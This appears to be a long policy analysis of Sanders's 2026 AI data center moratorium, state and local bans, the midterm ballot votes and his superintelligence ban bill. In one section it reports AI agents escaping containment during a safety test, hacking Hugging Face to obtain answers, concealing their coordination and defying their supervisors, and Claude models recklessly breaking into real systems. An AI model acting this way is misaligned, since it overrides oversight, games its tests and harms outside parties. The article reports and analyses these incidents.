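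According to Furman, the stock market boom that came with the buildout has mattered more. Seven companies involved in the AI buildout account for around two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT came out, and people spend more when their shares go up. Including this effect, the AI boom had raised GDP by 0.6% and cut unemployment by 0.3 points. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, had also said that AI spending might be keeping the country out of recession through investment and this wealth effect.

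In Furman's model, if the boom ended and the stock gains disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, "nothing resembling a recession". Lower interest rates would cushion the fall. The boom has helped keep rates high, which holds back housing and other building. After adjusting for costs, construction of offices, factories and other nonresidential buildings, excluding data centers and power projects, fell by 13% in a year.

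Furman warns that this is only one model, and he simulated the end of a boom, not a law that stops work overnight. The way companies finance data centers could make a sudden halt more damaging. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the capital spending of the five biggest cloud companies to exceed their operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time. They increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and private loans, and much of the debt is owed by separate companies that own the buildings.

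A 1 GW campus costs about $41 billion. If the law stopped one halfway through construction, its owner would have debts but no tenant paying rent, and could default. Losses could then spread to banks, insurers and pension funds. A model in which a bust is a boom in reverse would probably leave out much of this. Congress could reduce the danger by letting companies finish what they had started, but the halt would then have less effect on AI.

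These figures also leave out the long-term cost of delaying productivity gains from AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff study by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that AI's effect on productivity had so far been small. A brief halt in 2026 would therefore have reduced current output only slightly. But if AI is about to make the economy much more productive, as its developers expect, each year of delay would cost far more than the lost construction.

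### "Reap what you sow"

In late November 2026, an interviewer on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* asked Sanders whether he knew that stopping all AI data centers "tomorrow" would cause an immediate recession. Sanders replied that "maybe they should have thought about that" before putting so much money into a technology whose leaders said they did not know where it was going. He said he was "more than aware" that AI significantly affected the economy, and added, "Reap what you sow" (Tangermann, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers*).

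In the quoted words, Sanders neither accepted nor disputed the prediction. The conservative site Townhall still presented this as a confession in *Sanders Admits AI Data Center Ban Could Cause a Recession* (Bolt, 2026), and Tangermann wrote that Sanders thought a recession looked inevitable.

Sanders could have disputed it. The question was about stopping all AI data centers, but his bill would leave existing ones running, and Furman had published his estimate three weeks earlier. Instead, Sanders blamed the companies. That may be fair to them, but it was a weak answer from a senator whose case for a moratorium began with protecting workers. In a recession, electricians and restaurant workers would lose their jobs too, and they did not decide to invest in AI.

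### Construction jobs and the unions

Data centers create many jobs during construction and few afterward. The Washington Times article puts the construction workforce for one center at about 1,500. In 2024, Virginia's legislative auditors reported a similar peak but found that a typical center there employed only about 50 people once it opened. A halt would therefore hurt construction workers most, and quickly.

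Construction unions have come to depend on data center work. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026), data centers supply at least 40% of the hours worked by members of the building trades council in central Ohio, and at least half for one electricians' local in the Washington area. North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), a federation representing more than 3 million workers, had a record number of members and apprentices in 2025. "Now all of the sudden everyone is against it," said Jason Parker, who heads Virginia's building trades council, in E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*. MultiState, a government relations firm, reports that the electricians' union, the IBEW, encourages its members to oppose data center bans.

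Other unions worry more about what AI will do to their members once the data centers open. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* reports that about half a dozen leaders of AFL-CIO unions stood with Sanders in April when he called on Congress to pass a moratorium. NABTU also belongs to the AFL-CIO, the largest American labor federation. Shapero's *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* reports that Sanders asked at a press conference with union leaders how anyone could "throw millions of people out on the street" without a plan.

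Supporters and opponents of a moratorium both have good reasons. A halt could put an electrician at a data center site out of work this month, while an accountant might lose a job to AI in five years or not at all. But the construction jobs are temporary anyway, and the jobs lost to automation could be gone permanently.

The bill requires union jobs at any data center built after the halt, which ought to appeal to the building trades, but they would have to give up the work they have now for better terms on work that might never come. NABTU (2026) prefers to get those terms without a halt, and in January it endorsed the Power for the People Act, a Senate bill that would set labor standards for data center construction. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) suggests a way to bring the two sides together. The socialist magazine argues that because the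 public has turned against AI, construction unions are in a good position to demand job protection and a share of AI companies' profits. A credible threat of a moratorium would help them do that, even if they never wanted it to pass.

### The wrong target, or a useful threat

The industry's main public objection is about access. Cy McNeill of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, warned that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services" and would make the country less competitive, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers*. Rationing is a real concern for AI services. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If that growth suddenly stopped while demand kept rising, companies would have to raise prices or limit use. Email and ordinary websites are less at risk because the bill exempts many conventional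 data centers. But the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears that construction bans could hold back cloud computing and quantum computing as well as AI.

Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026) called the bill heavy-handed and said it would harm the Americans it was meant to protect. The White House wants light regulation of AI itself. In its March 2026 framework, it asked Congress to protect children and keep electricity costs down, but also to override state AI laws it considered too burdensome.

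Purser's criticism in Asterisk is more awkward for the moratorium's supporters because Purser shares many of Sanders's concerns about AI. Purser calls the moratorium a "double-bank shot" because it regulates buildings to limit compute and limits compute to slow AI. Congress could act more directly, for instance by giving a federal AI safety institute the power to test advanced models, protecting whistleblowers and expanding unemployment insurance. Purser also fears that a bill led by progressives would make AI safety look like a left-wing cause just when it needs Republican votes.

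In the exchange on Asterisk, the reader who defended the export ban called the bill the closest thing to a pause that anyone in office was offering. Purser agreed, and said the bill would at least marginally slow AI if it could pass. They still disagreed about the politics. Direct regulation may be better designed, but Congress had not passed it either, and a construction halt, unlike testing rules, already appeals to many voters for other reasons.

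Another reader thought this was the bill's real value, since it could introduce people worried about water and jobs to the larger risks of AI. Understanding AI is less sure the coalition can last. Its author, who went to an AI safety protest in San Francisco, writes that many safety advocates think the complaints about water are exaggerated, while some people on the left dismiss warnings about human extinction as industry hype. Brian Merchant, who writes about AI and labor, said Sanders's remarks on extinction were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Even the bill's two sponsors may disagree about its purpose. In August, Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff declined to comment to Axios on Sanders's idea of halting the technology.

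Some supporters mainly see the moratorium as a way to gain bargaining power. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, sees data center policy as a chance to "shift the balance of power away from private interests". Its *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* recommends a halt until public protections are in place, and says that any federal rules should leave states and towns free to impose stricter ones. Understanding AI similarly argues that the bill would give local opponents an immediate reprieve, and give advocates of AI safety, child welfare and labor rights something to trade for the laws they want.

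The call for a moratorium can influence policy even if no moratorium is enacted. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. He warned that the White House was taking a risk by counting on such limited rules, because if it did not get them, "plan B is Bernie at the moment". The AI company Anthropic had given Carson's group $20 million, so at least one developer was already paying to promote a middle course.

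The pressure this creates depends on whether the industry thinks a halt could happen. In spring 2026, one experienced forecaster told Understanding AI that the bill's chance of passing was "less than zero". Companies had much more reason to worry about states and towns, which could stop a data center without Congress.

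## States, cities and voters take up the question, February to November 2026

States and towns could act without Congress because they already controlled the permits and zoning that data centers need. On 23 February 2026, three days after the Stanford town hall, Denver's mayor announced a moratorium in the city. Sanders recalled in a statement from his Senate office that his own proposal had struck people as a "radical, fringe and Luddite idea" a few months earlier. "Well, not anymore," he wrote. He did not say how long Denver's pause would last or how large a data center had to be for it to apply. Most local pauses are short and give officials time to write rules on where data centers may go and what they must pay for.

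In March, Sanders's office put the number of communities with local moratoriums at more than 100, a figure that is hard to check. *Before Breaking Ground*, a guide for local governments from the Federation of American Scientists, reviewed 42 local ordinances and ballot measures and found that 33 had passed in 2026. That is consistent with moratoriums spreading rapidly, but the list is incomplete and includes noise and environmental rules as well as moratoriums. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, said in July that about half a dozen towns in his district had recently imposed moratoriums or rejected major projects (Siegel 2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*). His district is not typical, because New Jersey is one of the places where data centers have raised bills most, but his account makes a national total above 100 believable.

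### New York's pause

New York was the first state to impose a statewide moratorium, and its legislature and governor chose different versions. On 4 June the legislature passed a one-year halt to state permits for new data centers with a peak demand of 20 MW or more, according to the law firm Davis Polk's client note *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). The Senate voted 44 to 16 and the Assembly 102 to 39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

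On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a narrower pause by executive order. It stops the state from issuing discretionary environmental permits to new or expanding data centers that can use at least 50 MW. Developers whose applications the state already considered complete can go ahead. According to MeriTalk SLG's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year*, the order exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, and does not affect local permits.

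Hochul's announcement, published by WebWire as *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, describes a pause of up to a year while the state studies how data centers affect energy, water and air. The pause ends once the state has set its standards, which will be around July 2027 if the study takes the full year. However, Foley's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026) notes that the order contains no fixed deadline, so a late study would prolong the pause.

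Hochul also wants large data centers to pay more for their electricity or supply their own, and to lose their sales tax exemption. One of the largest projects at stake is a $19.4 billion data center in Genesee County. A Hochul staff member expected the order to affect it if it still needed discretionary permits, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026).

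The order resembles Singapore's pause more than Sanders's bill, because the officials who stopped the permits are also writing the rules that will replace the order.

| | New York's order | The Moratorium Act |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest site covered | 50 MW | Just over 20 MW with powerful racks or liquid cooling; any size if it runs AI "at scale" |
| What stops | New state environmental permits | Construction and upgrades, including work under way |
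| Exemptions | Manufacturing, medical care, education, research | None |
| What ends it | State standards on energy, water and air | Laws on AI safety, jobs, wealth and data centers, plus a vote to end the halt |

New York's order regulates large users of power and water, whatever their computers do. It would cover a 60 MW site that runs ordinary business software on low-power racks, which the Moratorium Act probably would not. A 30 MW AI site would fall under the Moratorium Act but not the order. The order's terms do not depend on whether AI has become safer or how it affects jobs.

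### Maine and Texas

Maine nearly acted before New York. Its legislature passed LD 307, a bill to pause data centers of 20 MW or more until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. Mills had wanted an exemption for a project at a former paper mill in Jay. According to MultiState, communities around the country then turned to ballot measures as another way to regulate data centers. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that the bill could return because Maine's incoming governor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause.

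Texas matters much more to the industry. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had encouraged data centers, but on 21 September he told the state's environmental regulator to halt their permits (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). In November he lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who blamed him for the speed of construction and promised a moratorium until Texas passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Like the moratorium in Sanders's bill, hers would end once new laws passed, but the laws she wants all concern the effects of the data centers themselves. The legislative session that could pass them ends in mid-2027.

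In August, WNYC's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers* counted fourteen states besides New York that had considered restrictions. According to Stanciuc, Goldman Sachs estimated after the election that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned American capacity. If all of them stopped construction, the effect on AI could be substantial. But a developer can move a project from Texas to Oklahoma much more easily than to Abu Dhabi, and neither New York nor Texas has anything like the export ban in Sanders's bill. State pauses will probably move some construction elsewhere before they reduce the total.

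### Trump's reply to the towns

President Trump thought communities were turning down something valuable. "You can't fight it," he said in July. "You have to go with it." In August he said that if he were a mayor or governor with a chance to get a data center, "I would absolutely want it," and suggested that the industry needed better public relations, according to Raw Story's *Bernie Sanders challenges Trump to 'lead by example' with blistering proposal* (2026). He also posted that the only reason a community would not want data centers was that it wanted to end up "backwards and poor," according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026).

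Sanders told Trump to lead by example: "Have your friend Elon build one at Mar-a-Lago." Ocasio-Cortez made much the same joke.

Trump's argument has some merit. A data center can pay a lot of property tax while needing few schools or other services. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centers supply a large part of the county's revenue. But how much a town gains depends on its deal with the developer. One person FAS interviewed for its guide thought tax incentives were necessary to attract data centers, but warned that a town that gives away too much loses "the main reason you would want to get them". In Texas, the state's sales tax exemption for data centers costs a projected $3.3 billion, according to research that Ruddock cites. A town has sensible reasons to refuse a data center if it would get the noise and power lines but little of the revenue.

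### What the polls asked

Opposition to data centers is broad, but most pollsters asked about a building near the respondent's home.

| Poll | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, spring 2026 | An AI data center in their area | About 70% opposed, nearly half strongly |
| National poll released 20 August | A large data center in their community | 75% opposed, about 46% strongly |
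| NBC News exit poll, 3 November | A new data center in their community | 76% opposed |
| Bowling Green State University, October, Ohio only | A temporary ban on new data center construction | 71% in favor |

*Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports the Gallup result, and Raw Story reports the August result. Raw Story also reports that 61% of opponents in August were strongly opposed, which works out to about 46% of all respondents (0.75 × 0.61). *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports the Ohio poll. Cohen adds that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans were opposed in the Gallup survey, so Sanders was right when he told WNYC that the opponents included conservatives, progressives and moderates.

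None of these polls shows how many Americans want a national halt. Someone can oppose a data center nearby but welcome one in another county, and the three national polls do not distinguish that person from someone who wants a halt across the whole country.

The Ohio poll comes closest because its question covered construction in general. The 71% support for a ban is strong evidence that opposition there goes beyond people's own neighborhoods. But Ohio already has more than 200 data centers, so its residents have more reason than most to feel they have enough. The question was also about a temporary ban, while the Moratorium Act has no end date. Support might be lower if pollsters mentioned that or the export ban.

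Slade, Stockton and colleagues (2026) report in *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* that 72% of Gallup's respondents cited environmental or quality-of-life concerns about data centers. They wrote for More Perfect Union, a news outlet that sides with labor and opposes the data center boom. If the Gallup figure is right, the public's main complaints are ones that Sanders barely mentioned when he first called for a moratorium. Many Americans do share his larger fear, since about two-thirds told Politico's pollsters that advanced AI posed at least a "moderate" risk of destroying humanity, but they may not see a halt to construction as the way to prevent it.

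### The ballot measures of 3 November

In June, early results pointed to an easy win for a permanent ban on data centers in Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles (Baustin, 2026, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*). The midterm elections brought many more such votes, and supporters of limits won nearly all of them.

Reporters disagree about how many measures there were. CNBC's count, reported by Stanciuc, is the best documented. It includes 41 local measures in 10 states, 40 of which went against data centers. Ohio had 21 and Illinois had seven, together about two-thirds of the total. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, names the other eight states as California, Florida, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota and Wisconsin. Fortune counted 45 measures, according to Political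 Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026). In December, Giella reported in Newsweek that 46 of 47 restrictions had passed.

The differences probably come from what each reporter counted as a data center measure. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a results tracker, includes bans, limits on megawatts, votes on rezoning a particular site, agreements with developers, and advisory questions. Leaving out the advisory questions, or adding measures on industrial projects in general, would change the total. Ruddock reports thirteen states, perhaps because the Ballotpedia list Ruddock links to covers all of 2026.

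The figure of 46 of 47 looks less certain than 40 of 41. It matches the total from Slade and colleagues, who wrote on 10 November that all but one of 47 had passed, "with eight still being counted", but who also gave the number passed as 44 in the same article. Giella may have had final results by December, or may have repeated the earlier claim. "Passed" is also inaccurate for some of these votes, because people limited data centers by voting no on certain rezoning questions. The industry has only one clear win under either total.

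Slade and colleagues count 265,967 votes across all the measures, equal to roughly one in 400 midterm voters if turnout was close to 2022's. Of those votes, 77% were for limits. Almost the same share of voters in the NBC exit poll, 76%, opposed a data center in their own community. This suggests the local results reflect the national mood better than one might expect from places where opponents had already organized. According to Mahoney, citizens had put more than half of the measures on the ballot themselves.

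### What kinds of limits passed

Many of the new rules are permanent and so go further than Sanders, who had asked only for a pause. Voters in the Ohio cities of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 MW, according to Trapnell, while Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned them outright. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter.

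The 25 MW limit still allows ordinary data centers. A hospital group or a bank could build a 10 MW site for its own records, but a 1 GW AI campus would be forty times the limit. The limit is a cruder test than the one in the Moratorium Act, but a city can enforce it by checking the application for a grid connection.

Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group of volunteers, supported charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and voters approved all ten. Several passed with more than 70% of the vote. "I mean, these were not just barely wins," Jessica Baker, one of its founders, told Ruddock.

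Piqua's voters also removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed a Meta data center of up to 1.4 GW. Their removal may do more than the ban to deter local officials from backing future proposals.

Some of the Illinois measures were advisory questions, which tell officials what voters want but do not bind them. Mahoney therefore overstates the results in writing that, outside Harwood, voters either banned construction or halted every planned data center in their towns.

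### Where the industry won

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people near Fargo. Its residents voted 325 to 105 against a measure to tighten the review of large industrial projects, according to Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. Under the measure, developers would have needed an independent technical review and at least one public hearing, and the city would have had to justify any approval in writing with substantial evidence.

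The measure's defeat was a small victory for data centers, because it would not have banned anything or affected the multibillion-dollar data center that Applied Digital was already building in the town. Harwood's mayor, Blake Hankey, opposed the measure but also objected to treating the result as a simple vote on data centers. Residents who had pushed for the measure blamed a campaign against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). People in Harwood may have welcomed the project, disliked the extra procedure, or seen little point in a rule that came too late for the site they cared about.

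### Data centers in the races for office

Candidates who wanted limits did well too. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, wants to pause construction across the state. Slade and colleagues count six winning candidates for governor who support a moratorium and at least 47 for Congress who ran on a federal one, 17 of whom took seats from Republicans.

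It is much harder to tell whether the data center issue decided these races. In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But people often call an issue important when a pollster raises it, and the question combined data centers with AI. Ruddock notes that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race, and voters were also angry about prices, corruption and immigration raids.

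Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans it listed as defeated were "boosters" on its scorecard of AI policy. But Democrats won by a landslide, so to show that supporting AI lost these Republicans votes, Newsweek would have to compare them with Republicans who held similar seats and survived. Democratic-aligned campaigns and groups spent $140 million on advertisements against data centers, according to Newsweek, while a network funded by AI investors and executives spent millions on its preferred candidates and, in Ruddock's judgment, gained little from it.

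### How much of this was Sanders's doing

The local movement is older than Sanders's proposal. Mahoney traces it largely to Memphis, where Black-led groups such as Memphis Community Against Pollution had fought xAI over pollution and the lack of public oversight. In Georgia, anger about utility bills became a major issue in the 2025 elections, when Democrats won two seats on the commission that regulates electricity rates. Sanders posted his first video on the subject a month later. He acknowledged some of this in his statement on Denver, writing that the mayor was following the lead of city councils and state officials across the country.

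The new rules also reflect little of Sanders's argument about AI. They limit megawatts, change zoning or require studies of water and power, and none of those described here mentions job losses or AI safety. This is weaker evidence about voters' motives than it seems, because a city council cannot regulate a language model. A voter who was frightened of AI would have had to vote for the same megawatt limit as voters with other concerns.

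Sanders has a much stronger claim to credit for the national demand. Environmental groups made it first, but he brought it into Congress, and he and Ocasio-Cortez turned it into a bill that candidates could endorse. Less than a year later, dozens of people won seats in Congress after promising a federal moratorium. Rising utility bills and heavy advertising would have led some of them to make that promise without him. I suspect that if Sanders had never spoken about data centers, the votes in Ohio would have looked much the same, but that far fewer Democrats would have called for a national halt.

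### House Democrats and the Moratorium Act

The most important of those Democrats is Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received the House version of the bill. He called for a national moratorium on 24 June, the day Ocasio-Cortez introduced that bill (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*). Pallone attributed his decision to opposition in his district. Kathy Castor of Florida, another senior Democrat on the committee, said he had told her that local governments were sending him resolutions against data centers "all the time".

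By late July he had softened his position. He told Siegel that he would first pursue "federal guardrails", meaning rules on pollution, siting and household bills, and that a moratorium was a real possibility if those failed. His staff had spent four months questioning Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and other companies about their energy use and dealings with local communities. Keeping a moratorium as a threat puts him somewhere between Sanders and Khanna.

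Democratic leaders were more cautious. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, said he had not endorsed a moratorium. Chuck Schumer, his counterpart in the Senate, said that Democrats wanted data centers to pay their fair share but that "we have not said, 'Don't build data centers.'" Castor understood Pallone's reasons but did not think Congress could "just stop everything now".

At a Food & Water Watch event outside the Capitol on 17 November, two weeks after the election, House Democrats urged Congress to pass the Moratorium Act. According to the Times Republican, the speakers included Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the committee that controls which bills reach the House floor, and Chellie Pingree of Maine, whose daughter Hannah is the state's incoming governor. Two members-elect, Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan, also called for a moratorium. McGovern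 said the White House was "asleep at the switch when it comes to AI", while Pingree talked about electricity prices, the grid, and air and water.

The next day, the Energy and Commerce Committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, still firmly opposed a pause, according to Patteson and Merino (2026) in *Daily on Energy*. He had backed a much milder bill that would require states to consider making data centers pay for the electricity infrastructure they need.

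The House bill had 14 cosponsors among the chamber's 435 members at the end of August, the latest count on record. The 47 or more winning candidates whom Slade and colleagues counted would be a much larger group, though some of them ran for the Senate, and promising a moratorium in a campaign is easier than cosponsoring this particular bill.

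## From halting construction to pausing advanced AI, April to December 2026

By November, when House Democrats were urging Congress to pass the Moratorium Act, Sanders had a second bill, aimed at AI itself rather than data centers. In the spring, his main demand had still been about data centers. In an April article, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, he called for a halt to construction "until strong national safeguards are in place". He blamed Congress's inaction on an AI industry that had already spent more than $185 million to prevent regulation. Five months later, he proposed prison terms for people who build the most powerful systems.

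### Talks with China and a public stake in AI

A halt in the United States does little to slow China, and in late April Sanders began to address that problem by bringing American and Chinese scientists together at the Capitol to discuss the dangers of AI. In May, before a meeting between President Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, his Senate office published *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, which reported the scientists' warning that the world was "woefully unprepared". Sanders wanted the two leaders to let top scientists share technical information and develop "AI redlines" about dangerous behavior.

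An agreement of this kind would answer the objection that a pause hands the lead to China, but only if each country could verify the other's compliance. Satellites can spot a new data center but can't show what its computers are training, so a red line about behavior would probably require inspectors or tests inside companies. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called in September for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

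According to Common Dreams, Sanders put forward a plan in June to make the public a part-owner of the biggest AI companies. He called it the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that a one-time tax on the companies' stock would pay for the fund. Gioino puts the payments to Americans at $1,000 a year.

Paying $1,000 to each of about 340 million people would cost $340 billion a year. If the fund paid out 5% of its value annually, it would need $6.8 trillion. The payments would therefore depend on AI companies being extremely valuable for a long time, but the pause Sanders also proposes could lower their share prices and reduce the payments. However, a law creating the fund would meet one of the Moratorium Act's conditions for resuming construction, which is that a law share AI wealth with the public.

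In August, Sanders asked Vermonters for their opinions on AI in *Sen. Sanders seeks Vermonters’ views on AI, robotics technology*, where he still presented the moratorium as his way to slow the technology down. That month he also asked three companies to stop developing AI, which no law limiting construction would require.

### The August letter

Sanders wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta after all three companies reported that their AI models had broken into other organizations' computers. "Pause AI development," he wrote. "It is not too late to avoid disaster." He said that he and his Senate colleagues would act if the executives did not.

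He argued mainly that the companies had already promised to stop in these circumstances. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which his Senate office released a few weeks later, quotes the promises. In 2025, Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely. In 2023, Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if they outpaced its safeguards.

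All these promises are conditional, and each company decides whether its own condition has been met. Sanders said that AI had reached "a critical threshold". A company could reply that a break-in during a test showed that the test was badly built, and that it could fix the test without halting everything else. This dispute is a good reason for someone other than the company to decide.

Sanders's office also said that none of the three had taken "meaningful steps" to honor its promise. That claim became harder to defend later in September, when OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). But withholding one model was much less than the pause Sanders had requested, and OpenAI released a successor in November.

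A voluntary pause by three companies would also have left Google and xAI free to continue, and each of the three had reason to fear losing customers and staff to them. Competitors who agree to hold back products risk violating antitrust law. A law that binds every company avoids both problems.

Sanders also warned in the letter that AI could lead to biological weapons that kill tens of millions of people. He cited a new study in the journal *Science* and wrote that "AI has been used for the first time ever to create new viruses." That claim of a first was probably out of date, because researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford had announced working AI-designed viruses in September 2025. Those viruses infect bacteria, not people, and the team had kept viruses that infect humans out of the model's training data. The work makes Sanders's fear more plausible, since someone else could skip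 that precaution, but it is still far from a weapon.

### The agents that broke into other systems

In the most striking case Sanders cites, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The agents were looking for answers to an assignment. They tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

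Sanders's office says the agents got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of messages. The messages it quotes include "There is a shared message board", "We should obey collective" and "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

Three lines from tens of thousands are a poor guide to what most of the agents were doing, and his office presumably chose them because they are frightening. Language models also produce dramatic text easily, so the words alone are weak evidence of a wish to survive or rebel. The agents' actions are better evidence, since they got around technical restrictions, worked together and concealed it, all to get the answers to a test. Nothing suggests they wanted power, which is reassuring, but their willingness to break the law for such an ordinary goal raises doubts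 about how well they can be controlled.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four break-ins by its Claude models during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In these cases the models did not break out of anything, and the company found no attempt at concealment. Sanders's statement that the AI was "escaping human control" therefore fits OpenAI's agents better than Anthropic's. Anthropic still judged that its models had behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and carried on recklessly.

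The reassuring interpretation is that the companies ran risky tests with weak barriers, found the failures and can build better barriers. None of the known break-ins came close to a catastrophe. The worrying interpretation is that the same companies plan to give far more capable models more freedom, and that one of them took two weeks to notice 1,000 misbehaving agents. Both interpretations support stricter rules for testing, but only the second supports a general pause, and only if models improve faster than the methods for controlling them.

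Some researchers doubt that superintelligence is the right thing to fear. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy slowly and that ordinary measures, such as audits, monitoring and access limits, can keep people in charge. Their point about access applies directly to the 2026 break-ins. But they wrote before those incidents and much of the recent progress, so their confidence in such measures has not yet been tested against models as capable as today's.

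### What the Superintelligence Act would do

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. Between those dates, Sanders held a private, bipartisan briefing for senators with Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. He also spoke at an AI conference that drew Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser.

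The act would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause work on "advanced" AI. The bill's summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

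After the pause, a company would go through several steps to build an advanced model:

1. It would get a charter from the department, which it would need in order to build or sell advanced AI at all.
2. It would submit a plan before starting development.
3. The department would monitor the system for dangerous abilities and supervise the removal of any it found.
4. The company would need final approval before releasing the model to the public.

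This goes much further than other proposals from the same month. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in the House. Under that act, a federal standards agency would publish guidelines for using AI agents safely. Common Dreams notes that companies could ignore them.

The length of the pause would depend heavily on the president, who appoints the heads of departments. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010 and took longer to write its major rules. A new AI department might move as quickly if the president wanted it to succeed. A president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. To end the pause sooner, a president could quickly fill the posts with people from the industry and have them write lenient rules. The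 Moratorium Act avoids this weakness by leaving the decision to Congress, which might never make it.

Anyone who tried to violate or get around the act could face up to 20 years in prison, and a court could dissolve an offending company, which Sanders's office calls the "corporate death penalty". His office compares the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, though some of those are harsher, with at least 25 years for making an atomic weapon without authorization. The comparison is still revealing because the law punishes people for making such a weapon whether or not it ever harms anyone. The European Union's AI Act relies instead on fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover (Ganglani, 2026, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). A chief executive can't treat a prison term as a business expense, as a company can with even a large fine.

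### Would today's models count as superintelligence?

American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids. The definition of superintelligence is therefore the most important wording in the bill, and it changed in September.

In the summary Sanders and Casar published with the announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covered any system with capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. According to Stan, the bill they later introduced required a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. A model that equaled people in 30 of 100 kinds of mental work would arguably meet the first definition, but to meet the second it would have to outperform them in at least 51.

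The answer also depends on which humans you compare the models with, and the September summary doesn't specify this. Today's best models write, translate, program and solve mathematical problems better than most adults. They also match experts in some fields. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 unpublished theoretical physics calculations right in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026). Each calculation would typically take a world expert up to about a day.

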